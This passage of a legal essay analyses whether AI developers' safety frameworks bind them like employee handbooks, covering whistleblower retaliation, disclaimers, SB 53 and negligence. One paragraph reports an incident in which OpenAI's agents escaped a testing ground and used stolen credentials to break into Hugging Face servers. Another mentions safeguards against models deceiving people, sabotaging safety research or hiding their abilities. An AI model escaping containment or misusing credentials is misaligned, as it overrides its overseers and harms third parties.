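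NYNEX had printed a disclaimer on the page facing its assurance. Under the disclaimer, the code created no contractual rights "of any kind" and the company could end anyone's employment "at any time and for any reason", unless a union agreement applied. Only a signed written agreement could change this. The trial judge thought the specific assurance prevailed over the general disclaimer, but New York's highest court disagreed. In *Lobosco v. NY Tel. Co./Nynex* (2001), Judge Ciparick called the assurance "nebulous" and wrote that an employee who relies on a promise must also be held to the disclaimer.

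This disclaimer avoided nearly every fault that judges had found in earlier ones. It was next to the promise and dealt with dismissal in plain words, so it is hard to say that NYNEX hid anything. But the assurance was there to persuade staff to report colleagues, which helps the company and may make enemies for the person who reports. A company that wants such reports but reserves the right to dismiss the people who make them should say so next to its request. Lobosco also had little else to rely on, because New York did not recognize a claim for dismissing someone who exposes an employer's illegal conduct, and the state's whistleblower statute did not apply to his facts.

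### Ruth takes a job at an AI developer

Suppose Ruth leaves the freight company to schedule safety tests at a California AI developer whose policy has the same wording as Anthropic's. Her signed offer letter says either side can end the job at any time. She discovers that her team skipped some tests and reports it, and a week later her manager dismisses her.

| Question | The promise to protect her from retaliation | The promise to test models |
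|---|---|---|
| Is it definite? | Probably, because the company must investigate and correct any breach it confirms | Only if the company committed to particular tests or deadlines |
| Did the company communicate it to staff? | Yes, by publishing the policy | Yes, in the same way |
| Did she keep working? | Yes, though some states also ask whether the promise was the reason | The same |
| Is there a disclaimer? | Not in the policy, apart from the label "voluntary" | The same, except for goals the company calls "not hard commitments" |
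| Did she sign an at-will agreement? | Yes, and this is the company's best defense | Yes, but it concerns only how her job can end |
| Did the company break the promise? | Yes, if she can show that it dismissed her for the report | Yes, if its records show that it skipped a promised test |
| Did she lose anything? | Her pay, and possibly shares | Nothing obvious |

Anthropic's promise to "protect reporters from retaliation" is no more specific than NYNEX's assurance, so a New York judge might call it nebulous too. However, Anthropic also promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates a report, wording very close to that in *Korslund*. Retaliating against Ruth would breach the policy, so the company would have to investigate that as well if she reported it. A Meta employee would have a weaker case until Meta finishes its protocol. An OpenAI employee would have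 a stronger case if the company has told staff what it will do to managers who retaliate, as DynCorp had.

In New Jersey it is enough that Ruth kept working, but in Washington she would have to show that she stayed because of the promise. Wall doubted that many employees rely on policies about dismissal. Safety researchers may be an exception, because some choose an employer partly for its safety policies and could easily find work elsewhere.

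She also has an argument that neither court discussed. A company that promises to protect people who report breaches is asking them to do something specific, so reporting a breach is a much more natural way to accept the promise than continuing to come to work. Similarly, someone offered a hundred dollars to walk across the Brooklyn Bridge accepts by walking across it. The argument is weaker if the company already requires its staff to report breaches, as DynCorp did, because an employee gives the company nothing new by doing what her job demands.

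The at-will letter is a serious obstacle, because courts applying California law have mostly refused to let an implied understanding override a signed at-will clause. Ruth could answer that the company may still dismiss her for being slow, or for no reason at all, but has given up one particular reason. The lawyer Russell Glazer thought that California law might allow a claim like this, and Washington's court let Korslund's go ahead despite his signed form. This is a better argument than a claim to just-cause protection, but a California judge could still reject it. If the company had demoted Ruth or taken away her duties, she would have a further answer, because a clause about ending a job doesn't cover how the company must treat her while she has it.

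Ruth's manager will probably give a different reason for dismissing her, as New York Telephone did with Lobosco. In *Toussaint*, the jury could decide whether the employer's stated reason was the real one. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, since Ruth must show that her manager knew the report was hers.

The promise on non-disparagement clauses differs in that employees would mostly use it to defend themselves. If a developer threatened a former engineer for criticizing its safety record, she could cite the policy. Promissory estoppel would suit her better than a contract argument, because she no longer works there and cannot accept the promise by staying. She would have to show that she spoke out because the company had said she could. If she had signed a clause forbidding the criticism, the company would argue that the signed contract overrides the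 policy.

### Promises about testing

A developer that skips a promised test may have broken a promise to its staff, but a court would have trouble deciding what the developer owes them. Contract damages normally put a person in the position she would have been in if the other side had kept its word. If the developer had run the tests, Ruth would have had the same job at the same salary. An employee who owns shares might even gain if skipping a test brings a release forward. A judge could award Ruth a token sum or, in theory, order the company to run the tests, but courts rarely order work they would have to supervise.

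Even very definite promises have the same problem. If Anthropic shared an unredacted Risk Report with only 50 employees instead of the promised 200, the breach would be easy to prove, but it's hard to see how the other 150 would have lost any money.

An employee could have a real loss if she had turned down a better-paid job because of the developer's testing policy. She would then need to prove that the policy was her reason, rather than the research or her colleagues, and that its wording was definite enough to rely on. The second point would be difficult to prove under most frameworks.

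The testing promises still help staff because they determine what an employee can report. Anthropic's protection covers reports of possible noncompliance with any part of its policy. A developer with the same wording might therefore owe Ruth nothing for skipping the test but owe her substantial compensation for dismissing her after she reported it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

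In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said that a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details, but said that its work required "a high degree of trust".

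Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation nonprofit. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside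 the company.

No news report by early December 2026 appears to mention a contract claim or any other lawsuit by the three, though they could have brought a private claim without publicity. The public accounts conflict on why they were dismissed, which is usually the central question in a retaliation case. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outsiders therefore have little to check either account against.

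### What California's whistleblower provisions add

SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some of their employees who report problems. Since January 2026, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's requirements for frontier developers, including the duty to follow its published framework. A developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

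An employee who sues under these provisions need not prove an offer, an acceptance or reliance, so the developer cannot defeat her claim by calling its policy voluntary or by pointing to a disclaimer, as Lobosco's employer did. An at-will clause is no defense either. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

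The law's main limit is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth might qualify because she schedules safety tests, but a salesperson who saw the same evidence probably would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the employees the law does cover, because it protects them more than any handbook promise would.

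California also has an older, general whistleblower law that protects employees in any role who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. An engineer who sued xAI and SpaceX relies on California's whistleblower protections, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary. He alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that its Grok model lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related answers. He also alleges that the company dismissed him days before he was due to present his safety recommendations, and that he lost equity compensation as a result.

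A developer's own promises can protect staff more broadly than the statutes do. Because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from its SB 53 framework, a breach of the policy alone may not break any law, and an employee who reports one might have statutory protection only if the breach also posed a serious danger to the public. Anthropic's promise covers all its staff and any breach of the policy, including a late Risk Report. The company's limits on non-disparagement clauses also leave people free to speak in public, whereas SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company. A salesperson at Anthropic who lost her job for reporting a late Risk Report would probably have to rely on the company's promise and persuade a judge that it is binding despite her at-will agreement.

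## Could users or the public rely on a safety framework as handbook readers do?

Unlike an employee who sues over a safety framework, most of its readers don't work for the company that wrote it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for skill at cyberattacks before release, then releases one without running the test. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a serious injury because the hospital has to delay his operation. A subscriber who pays $20 a month to use the model reads about the skipped test in the news, as does a shareholder who sees the company's share price fall.

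The table compares these three people with Ruth, whose freight company promised her two warnings in its handbook.

| Question | Ruth | Subscriber | Shareholder | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company make the promise to this person? | Yes, it gave her the handbook | Only as a member of the public | Only as a member of the public | Only as a member of the public |
| What did the person give in return? | Her work | A monthly fee, but for using the model | Money for shares, usually paid to another investor | Nothing |
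| Did the person read or rely on the promise? | New Jersey presumes that she relied on it | Probably not | Courts may presume it if the shares trade publicly | No |
| What could the person recover? | Lost wages | Perhaps part of the fee | Perhaps the loss on the shares | Compensation for the injury, if the developer was negligent |

The subscriber is most like an employee, because he has an ongoing relationship with the developer and can leave when he likes. But he already has a written contract, the terms of service, in which companies usually state that the terms are the whole agreement. He would also struggle to show a loss, since he got the access to the model that he paid for.

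The shareholder would turn to securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors. She would have to show that the company made a false statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that this cost her money. A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement, because the company may have meant to keep it when it made it. A false description is easier to attack, so the present-tense descriptions in OpenAI's governance framework would help a shareholder if one of them were untrue, even though they are hard to enforce as promises.

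A company can bind itself by contract to strangers. In 1892 an English court ordered the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to pay £100 to a Mrs. Carlill, because it had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The advertisement specified what readers had to do to earn the money, whereas a safety framework gives the public nothing to do. A developer's bug bounty, which offers a reward to anyone who finds a way past a model's filters, is much closer to the smoke ball advertisement, and a researcher who found one would have a good claim to the reward.

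### What the company gains

Justice Levin's theory in *Toussaint* rested on the benefit an employer gets from its workforce's trust. AI developers also benefit from their safety frameworks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants outside reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". If a company's benefit were enough to bind it, even the patient might have a claim.

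But Levin was describing an exchange between Blue Cross and its own employees. The patient had no dealings with the developer, and any goodwill the developer gained from its framework came from other people.

Factory workers faced this problem in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009). Wal-Mart's supply contracts required foreign suppliers to follow a code on pay, hours, forced labor and other conditions, and Wal-Mart told the public that it improved the lives of its suppliers' employees. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua alleged that suppliers often broke the code and that Wal-Mart knew it. They said that Wal-Mart had announced 92 percent of its 2004 inspections in advance, and that the low prices it paid and the short deadlines it set forced suppliers to break the rules.

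The workers' best evidence was a sentence in the code stating that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor the standards. Judges in handbook cases often read "will" as a promise. The Ninth Circuit held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect, so it had made its suppliers no promise that the workers could enforce. The sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the paragraph went on to describe consequences for suppliers that failed to comply but none for Wal-Mart if it did not inspect.

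That reading makes sense for a contract between a buyer and its suppliers, but not for a safety framework. A developer needs nobody's permission to test its own model, so "we will test" cannot mean that it reserves the right to do so. The patient has a more basic difficulty, because a stranger can enforce a promise in someone else's contract only if the parties meant him to have that right, and a framework on a website is not part of a contract with anyone. A developer could write its framework into a contract with a government agency or a large customer, but the two sides would probably add a clause ruling out claims by outsiders.

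The workers also argued that Wal-Mart had unjustly profited from their mistreatment. Judge Gould answered that a benefit alone does not create a debt, and that the connection between the workers and Wal-Mart was "too attenuated" because they had no prior relationship. The workers' argument is close to Levin's, made on behalf of outsiders, and the patient's claim would fail for the same reason theirs did.

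### Privacy policies

A privacy policy is a closer match for a safety framework than a supplier code is. The company publishes it on its website, describes limits on its own conduct, and knows that few customers will read it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA its passengers' names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries for research on airline security. Passengers sued, partly for breach of the privacy policy on the airline's website. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), Judge Hovland, a federal judge in North Dakota, dismissed the contract claim for three reasons:

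- Broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts.
- None of the passengers claimed to have read the policy or relied on it.
- None of them had described a loss that resulted from the breach.

All of these would count against the subscriber, but *Dyer* is weak authority. Hovland supported his point about broad statements with two cases about employers' policies, so he was applying handbook law to customers. But courts do enforce definite handbook promises, and he neither applied that part of the law nor discussed what Northwest's policy said. He also had only the airline's arguments on this claim, because the passengers had not answered them and were trying to drop the claim.

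A judge in Minnesota dismissed a parallel case because the passengers had not read the policy. Out-Law, a law firm's news site, quoted Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who thought courts should look at "what Northwest said it would do". Levin would have agreed. The judge in a similar case against JetBlue in effect took the same view, because he assumed that the airline's privacy policy was a contract although no passenger claimed to have read it. Goldman, in *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, thinks the judge was right that reading it did not matter. The JetBlue passengers still lost because they could not show that the disclosure had cost them money.

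Legal scholars disagree about how often courts treat privacy policies as contracts. A study of 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015, done for the American Law Institute's Restatement on consumer contracts, concluded that courts were seven times more likely to recognize a privacy policy as part of a contract than to reject it. Klass (2019), in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, reviewed the same decisions and found that only fifteen addressed the question, and that these favored recognition by less than three to one.

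Much of the gap comes from cases in which a company cited its own policy as a defense, arguing that customers had consented to what it did with their data. The drafters counted these cases as recognizing a contract, but Klass found that the judges had applied consent rules from tort law and statutes. He also noted that the vast majority of the decisions came from federal trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

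The lawyer Steven Weise replied on The ALI Adviser that the exact ratio doesn't matter if courts agree that a business can form a contract online when it follows the right steps. He pointed out that the drafters had since rewritten the disputed passage to say that a privacy policy is a contract only if it meets the ordinary requirements of contract law. The two sides are now fairly close. Neither side's count helps the patient much, because the typical plaintiff in these cases had bought something or used a service and provided personal data in the process.

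Companies can also disclaim a privacy policy. Delta Air Lines wrote that its policy is "not a contract and does not create any legal rights or obligations". In 2017 hackers got access to the data of customers who had booked on its website. One of them, Teresa McGarry, accepted that Delta had disclaimed any contract. Applying Levin's theory to customers instead of employees, she argued that the policy still created "reasonable expectations" that led people to buy tickets.

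The judge dismissed her claims in *McGarry v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2019), and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the next year in a brief unpublished decision. The judge relied heavily on a federal statute that stops states from adding to the obligations airlines take on themselves, and that statute would not protect an AI developer. *Do We Have a Contract?*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, therefore gives the disclaimer too much credit when it calls this the first time a court had found that a business owed customers no duty of privacy because of an express disclaimer.

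A regulator can act against a misleading public statement even if it created no contract. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the US Department of Transportation that Northwest Airlines had broken its own policy and deceived the public. The department dismissed the complaint. According to EFF, it found that the policy "did not unambiguously preclude" sharing data with the government, although Northwest had told passengers that they were "in complete control" of how it used their information. Judges following *Woolley* would instead have interpreted the unclear wording in the reader's favor.

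### Reading a framework like a handbook

If a judge overlooked these difficulties and read Anthropic's policy for the subscriber as she would read a handbook for Ruth, he could not learn from the word "voluntary" that Anthropic may skip one of its regular Risk Reports, as he could have from wording like Delta's. The promise to publish a report every three to six months is also definite enough to pass the Washington test from *Thompson*.

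Anthropic's promise about chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include filters, access controls and bug bounties, but adds that "specifics may change". It has promised a level of protection but no particular safeguard, and Anthropic would normally decide whether a new measure was as strong as the old one. A judge could still find a breach if Anthropic removed the filters and put nothing in their place.

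The wording is therefore the strongest part of the subscriber's case. If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, it would break a clear promise, but the subscriber would lose nothing a court could measure.

The rules on withdrawing a promise also work differently for outsiders. For example, Anthropic dropped a general commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had originally written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. "Requires" is mandatory language, though promises are usually explicit.

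Under the notice rule in *Bankey* and *Asmus*, Anthropic had probably kept the commitment for a reasonable time, about two years and five months. But it announced the new version on the day it took effect, so a Michigan judge might hold that the old commitment continued for a few more weeks or months, until readers had a fair chance to learn of the change. That would matter only if Anthropic broke the old commitment during that period.

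Under the consent rule in *Demasse*, Anthropic would have needed the other side's agreement to change its framework and would have had to give something in return. Justice Griffin thought it artificial to say that an employee makes a new contract every morning, but a monthly subscriber does renew every month, so his next payment would probably count as accepting the new version. A business with a three-year contract that included the framework could hold Anthropic to the old version until the contract expired. The public cannot consent to a change, so applying the rule to it would stop a developer from ever weakening a framework, and no court is likely to go that far.

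Anthropic could also argue, as ITT could not, that it had reserved the right to change its policy. GovAI notes that the first version included a commitment to update the policy regularly, and the Illinois court limited its consent rule to employers that had not reserved the right to change their handbooks. But updating a policy is not obviously the same as removing its main commitment, and a subscriber could make that objection.

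The consumer cases do not settle which rule would apply. *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which extended Klass's work, re-examined the decisions the Restatement's drafters had collected on companies changing their terms without the customer's agreement. It found nearly two-thirds of them irrelevant to the question.

### Disclaimed policies as evidence

Even a perfect disclaimer protects a company only against claims that it broke a promise. Suppose Ruth's handbook has the clear notice on its front page, and her manager dismisses her for being slow without giving her the two warnings. She has no contract claim, but she might sue for sex discrimination and show that the manager had warned every slow man twice. The handbook would then help her argue that slowness was a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. Employment courts admit such evidence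 even when the employer has disclaimed the policy, because the employee uses it to show how the company normally behaves. It does not always persuade them, since a manager may skip a step out of haste or ignorance.

The patient could use the developer's framework in a similar way. To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused his injury by that failure. Even with a disclaimer, the framework is good evidence of carelessness, because it shows that the developer knew its models might help with cyberattacks, knew of a test, and thought the test practical enough to announce.

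*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. On this reasoning, a developer could not excuse skipping a test by showing that its rivals skip it too.

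"Legal force" is too strong, because a jury can consider a standard and still decide that a company behaved reasonably without following it. Kierans and colleagues mainly have in mind standards from outside bodies, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer's own framework may be better evidence, since it shows what that company knew and believed it could do.

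The patient would still have to prove a duty of care, and the negligence claims in *Wal-Mart* failed on that point. The court held that Wal-Mart had not undertaken to protect the workers and that any inspections it made were "gratuitous". An AI developer is closer to the harm because it built the tool the criminals used, while Wal-Mart only bought goods from other people's factories. In both cases, however, someone else committed the deliberate wrong.

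The patient would also have difficulty proving causation, because they must show that the test would have led the developer to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. The developer will reply that the criminals could have used a rival's model instead. Anthropic already considers this kind of argument in its Risk Reports, under the name "marginal risk". But it also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. An injured person's lawyer would want to cite such an admission.

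A framework can also help the developer. A developer that followed a careful framework and kept records has good evidence that it took reasonable care, and Kierans and colleagues expect thorough documentation to reduce the liability of responsible companies. Some courts also limit the use of a company's own rules against it. In New York, for example, breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

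### Would companies promise less?

New York's rule addresses a worry that also appears in the handbook cases. Justice Cardine in Wyoming and Judge Schwelb in the District of Columbia both feared that employers would stop writing down their ordinary procedures if courts enforced them. A developer that expects to pay damages for every broken promise likewise has reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. Anthropic loosened its testing schedule after missing a deadline by three days, even though nobody was threatening to sue. The danger is probably greatest for Risk Reports, which are useful only if they are candid. A lawyer who expected a lawsuit would advise the company not to write that its model poses a significant risk.

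Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recognize that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. But their results suggest that such promises have limited value. The study scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from them, mostly in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

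These scores cover only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Some had probably done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible. Wang and colleagues' main complaint is that the public could not tell. They also found the commitments vaguely worded, so the lack of any penalty for breaking them had evidently not led the companies to be more precise.

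If a company can drop its promises, other companies may also be less willing to make them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some people considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless after Anthropic's February revision. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Employers' reaction to *Toussaint* and *Woolley* is the best available guide to what developers would do. Employers kept issuing handbooks, although Cardine had feared they would stop, and according to Befort nearly all of them added disclaimers. A developer that lost a lawsuit over its framework might also add a disclaimer, but this would hurt its reputation more than it hurt employers'. Few employees study the first page of a handbook, whereas journalists and regulators read safety frameworks closely, and a notice that nothing in the framework is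 a promise would make the news.

A developer could more quietly change "we will" to "we aim to". Outsiders could spot this by comparing versions, and Anthropic makes that easier by publishing marked-up copies of many of its revisions. But it lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the complete rewrite in which it dropped its general commitment.

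## What changes when a law requires a developer to follow its framework?

An employer can decide whether its handbook will bind it, which is why a clear disclaimer usually works. The largest AI developers have not had that choice in California since January 1, 2026. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer that departs from this framework breaks the law, even if nobody read the document, relied on it or gave anything in return.

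### What the Act requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its final weeks, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The fullest duties apply to developers of these models that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

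A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The topics include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The Legislature chose the topics but let developers decide the content. The committee called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

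California's law requires a large AI developer to describe how it "approaches" certain matters in a framework, and to "comply with" that framework, which turns the description into a duty. In *Strass*, Judge Schwelb thought Kaiser could describe its ordinary procedures without having to follow them. A large developer cannot do that in its statutory framework. When OpenAI writes there that it "maintains" a plan for responding to incidents, it has to maintain one.

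The Act also makes a breach easier to discover than a broken handbook promise. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Anyone can compare that report with the framework. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. A good-faith statement is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

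A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity, under the penalty provision printed in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The good-faith exemption covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its framework could therefore defend a statement that it had complied, but might still be penalized for the breach.

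Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, and the publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the subscriber and the injured hospital patient from the earlier example cannot. A covered employee can sue over retaliation, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reports that she can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees. The Act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), may help the patient indirectly. In them, the Legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers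 "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". The patient could cite this to argue that publishing a framework does not replace the ordinary duty of care.

### What could a disclaimer still do?

If a developer states on the first page of its statutory framework that nothing in the document creates a legal obligation, that disclaimer would be no defense against the Attorney General. The duty to comply comes from the Act, not from the developer's intentions. Similarly, Ruth's freight company could not avoid the minimum wage by disclaiming it in the handbook.

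The same disclaimer could still defeat a contract claim by an employee or a customer. The Act gives them no right to sue if the developer violates its framework, so they would have to argue that the developer had also made them a promise, and a disclaimer is a good answer to that argument. Other clauses could also help the developer against the state by limiting what the framework requires.

| Clause in the framework | Effect on the Attorney General's claim | Effect on an employee's contract claim |
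|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in this framework creates a legal obligation" | None | A strong defense |
| "The safeguards listed here are examples, and we may use others" | The developer need not use any particular safeguard | The same |
| "We may depart from this framework whenever we judge it necessary" | Little is left to break, though the state could argue that the document is not really a framework | A strong defense |

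OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no general denial of obligation, and its wording makes one less necessary. For instance, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This describes the company's approach to outside assessors, but OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply with a law requiring it to follow its framework. Similarly, an employer whose handbook says "we may give two written warnings" could give none and still follow the handbook.

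### Thirty days after the change

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require advance notice, whereas courts in Michigan and California expect an employer to give reasonable notice before it withdraws a handbook promise.

Suppose a developer deletes a testing rule on March 1, releases a model without the test on March 2, and publishes the revised framework on March 30. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on the release date. The Attorney General could answer that the Act requires a developer to follow and publish the same document, so an unpublished version cannot yet be its framework. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the public could spend a month relying on rules that no longer applied. But the 30-day allowance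 for publishing changes gives the developer a real argument. An employer that withdrew a promise on Monday and dismissed Ruth on Tuesday would have a much weaker argument.

The Act requires more than handbook law in one respect, because a developer must give reasons for changing its framework. Storer Broadcasting did not have to justify its move to at-will employment. But the Act sets no standard for the reasons, so a developer could apparently give the reason that its competitors do less, provided this was not misleading.

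Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". A developer can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly and explains why, as Anthropic did two months later with the general commitment in its voluntary policy. That policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the Act's 30-day limit. OpenAI has promised only to meet that limit.

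### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53.

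Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. According to the safety report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

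The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

The group's strongest point is about timing. If Ruth's company had promised two warnings "for poor work" and then explained in her dismissal letter that it meant only poor work by drivers, a New Jersey judge would ask how a reasonable employee had understood the handbook before the letter. A company should not be able to decide what its rule means in the same document that announces it did not apply the rule. OpenAI's reliance on substitute tests also fits poorly with the caution about uncertain thresholds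 that it later described in its governance framework.

OpenAI might still win in court. The Attorney General could ask the judge to read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as in *Woolley*. But he would be seeking a penalty, and judges may hesitate to punish a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. He would also have to show that OpenAI's judgment about autonomy was wrong, or that its framework did not leave that judgment to the company. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

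The dispute shows that making a vague promise compulsory does not make it clearer. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the Act, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. More detail would make cases like this easier to decide, but it would also produce more breaches like Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024.

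### Two documents

Developers have reduced their legal exposure by keeping their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identifies it as the first major AI company to publish such a framework. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where that policy differs from the law.

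OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost four months after the Codex release. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

The division lets a company announce an ambitious goal in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty if it falls short. Anthropic might not have set a public date for its automated search for ways around its filters if missing the date could have cost it $1 million. The division therefore partly answers the fear that legal liability makes companies promise less.

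But it also leaves some of the firmest promises outside the enforceable document. Anthropic's promises to share its Risk Reports with staff and to hold back a model when the company has a clear lead are in the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Someone who hears that California requires developers to follow their safety frameworks could easily assume that the law covers these promises.

The separation might not hold. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policies just as well. The Attorney General could argue that a document's label does not decide whether it is a framework. The developers could reply that the Act requires one framework and that they have said which one it is. That reply is probably good enough for Anthropic. OpenAI has blurred the line by writing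 that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and by referring readers of the governance framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. In *Weiner*, the employee's application form had incorporated the handbook, which helped his case. The state could similarly argue that OpenAI had incorporated at least the appendix.

The separation does not protect a developer from a charge of misleading the public, because the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers any document. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard that Anthropic knew did not exist, the company could owe a penalty.

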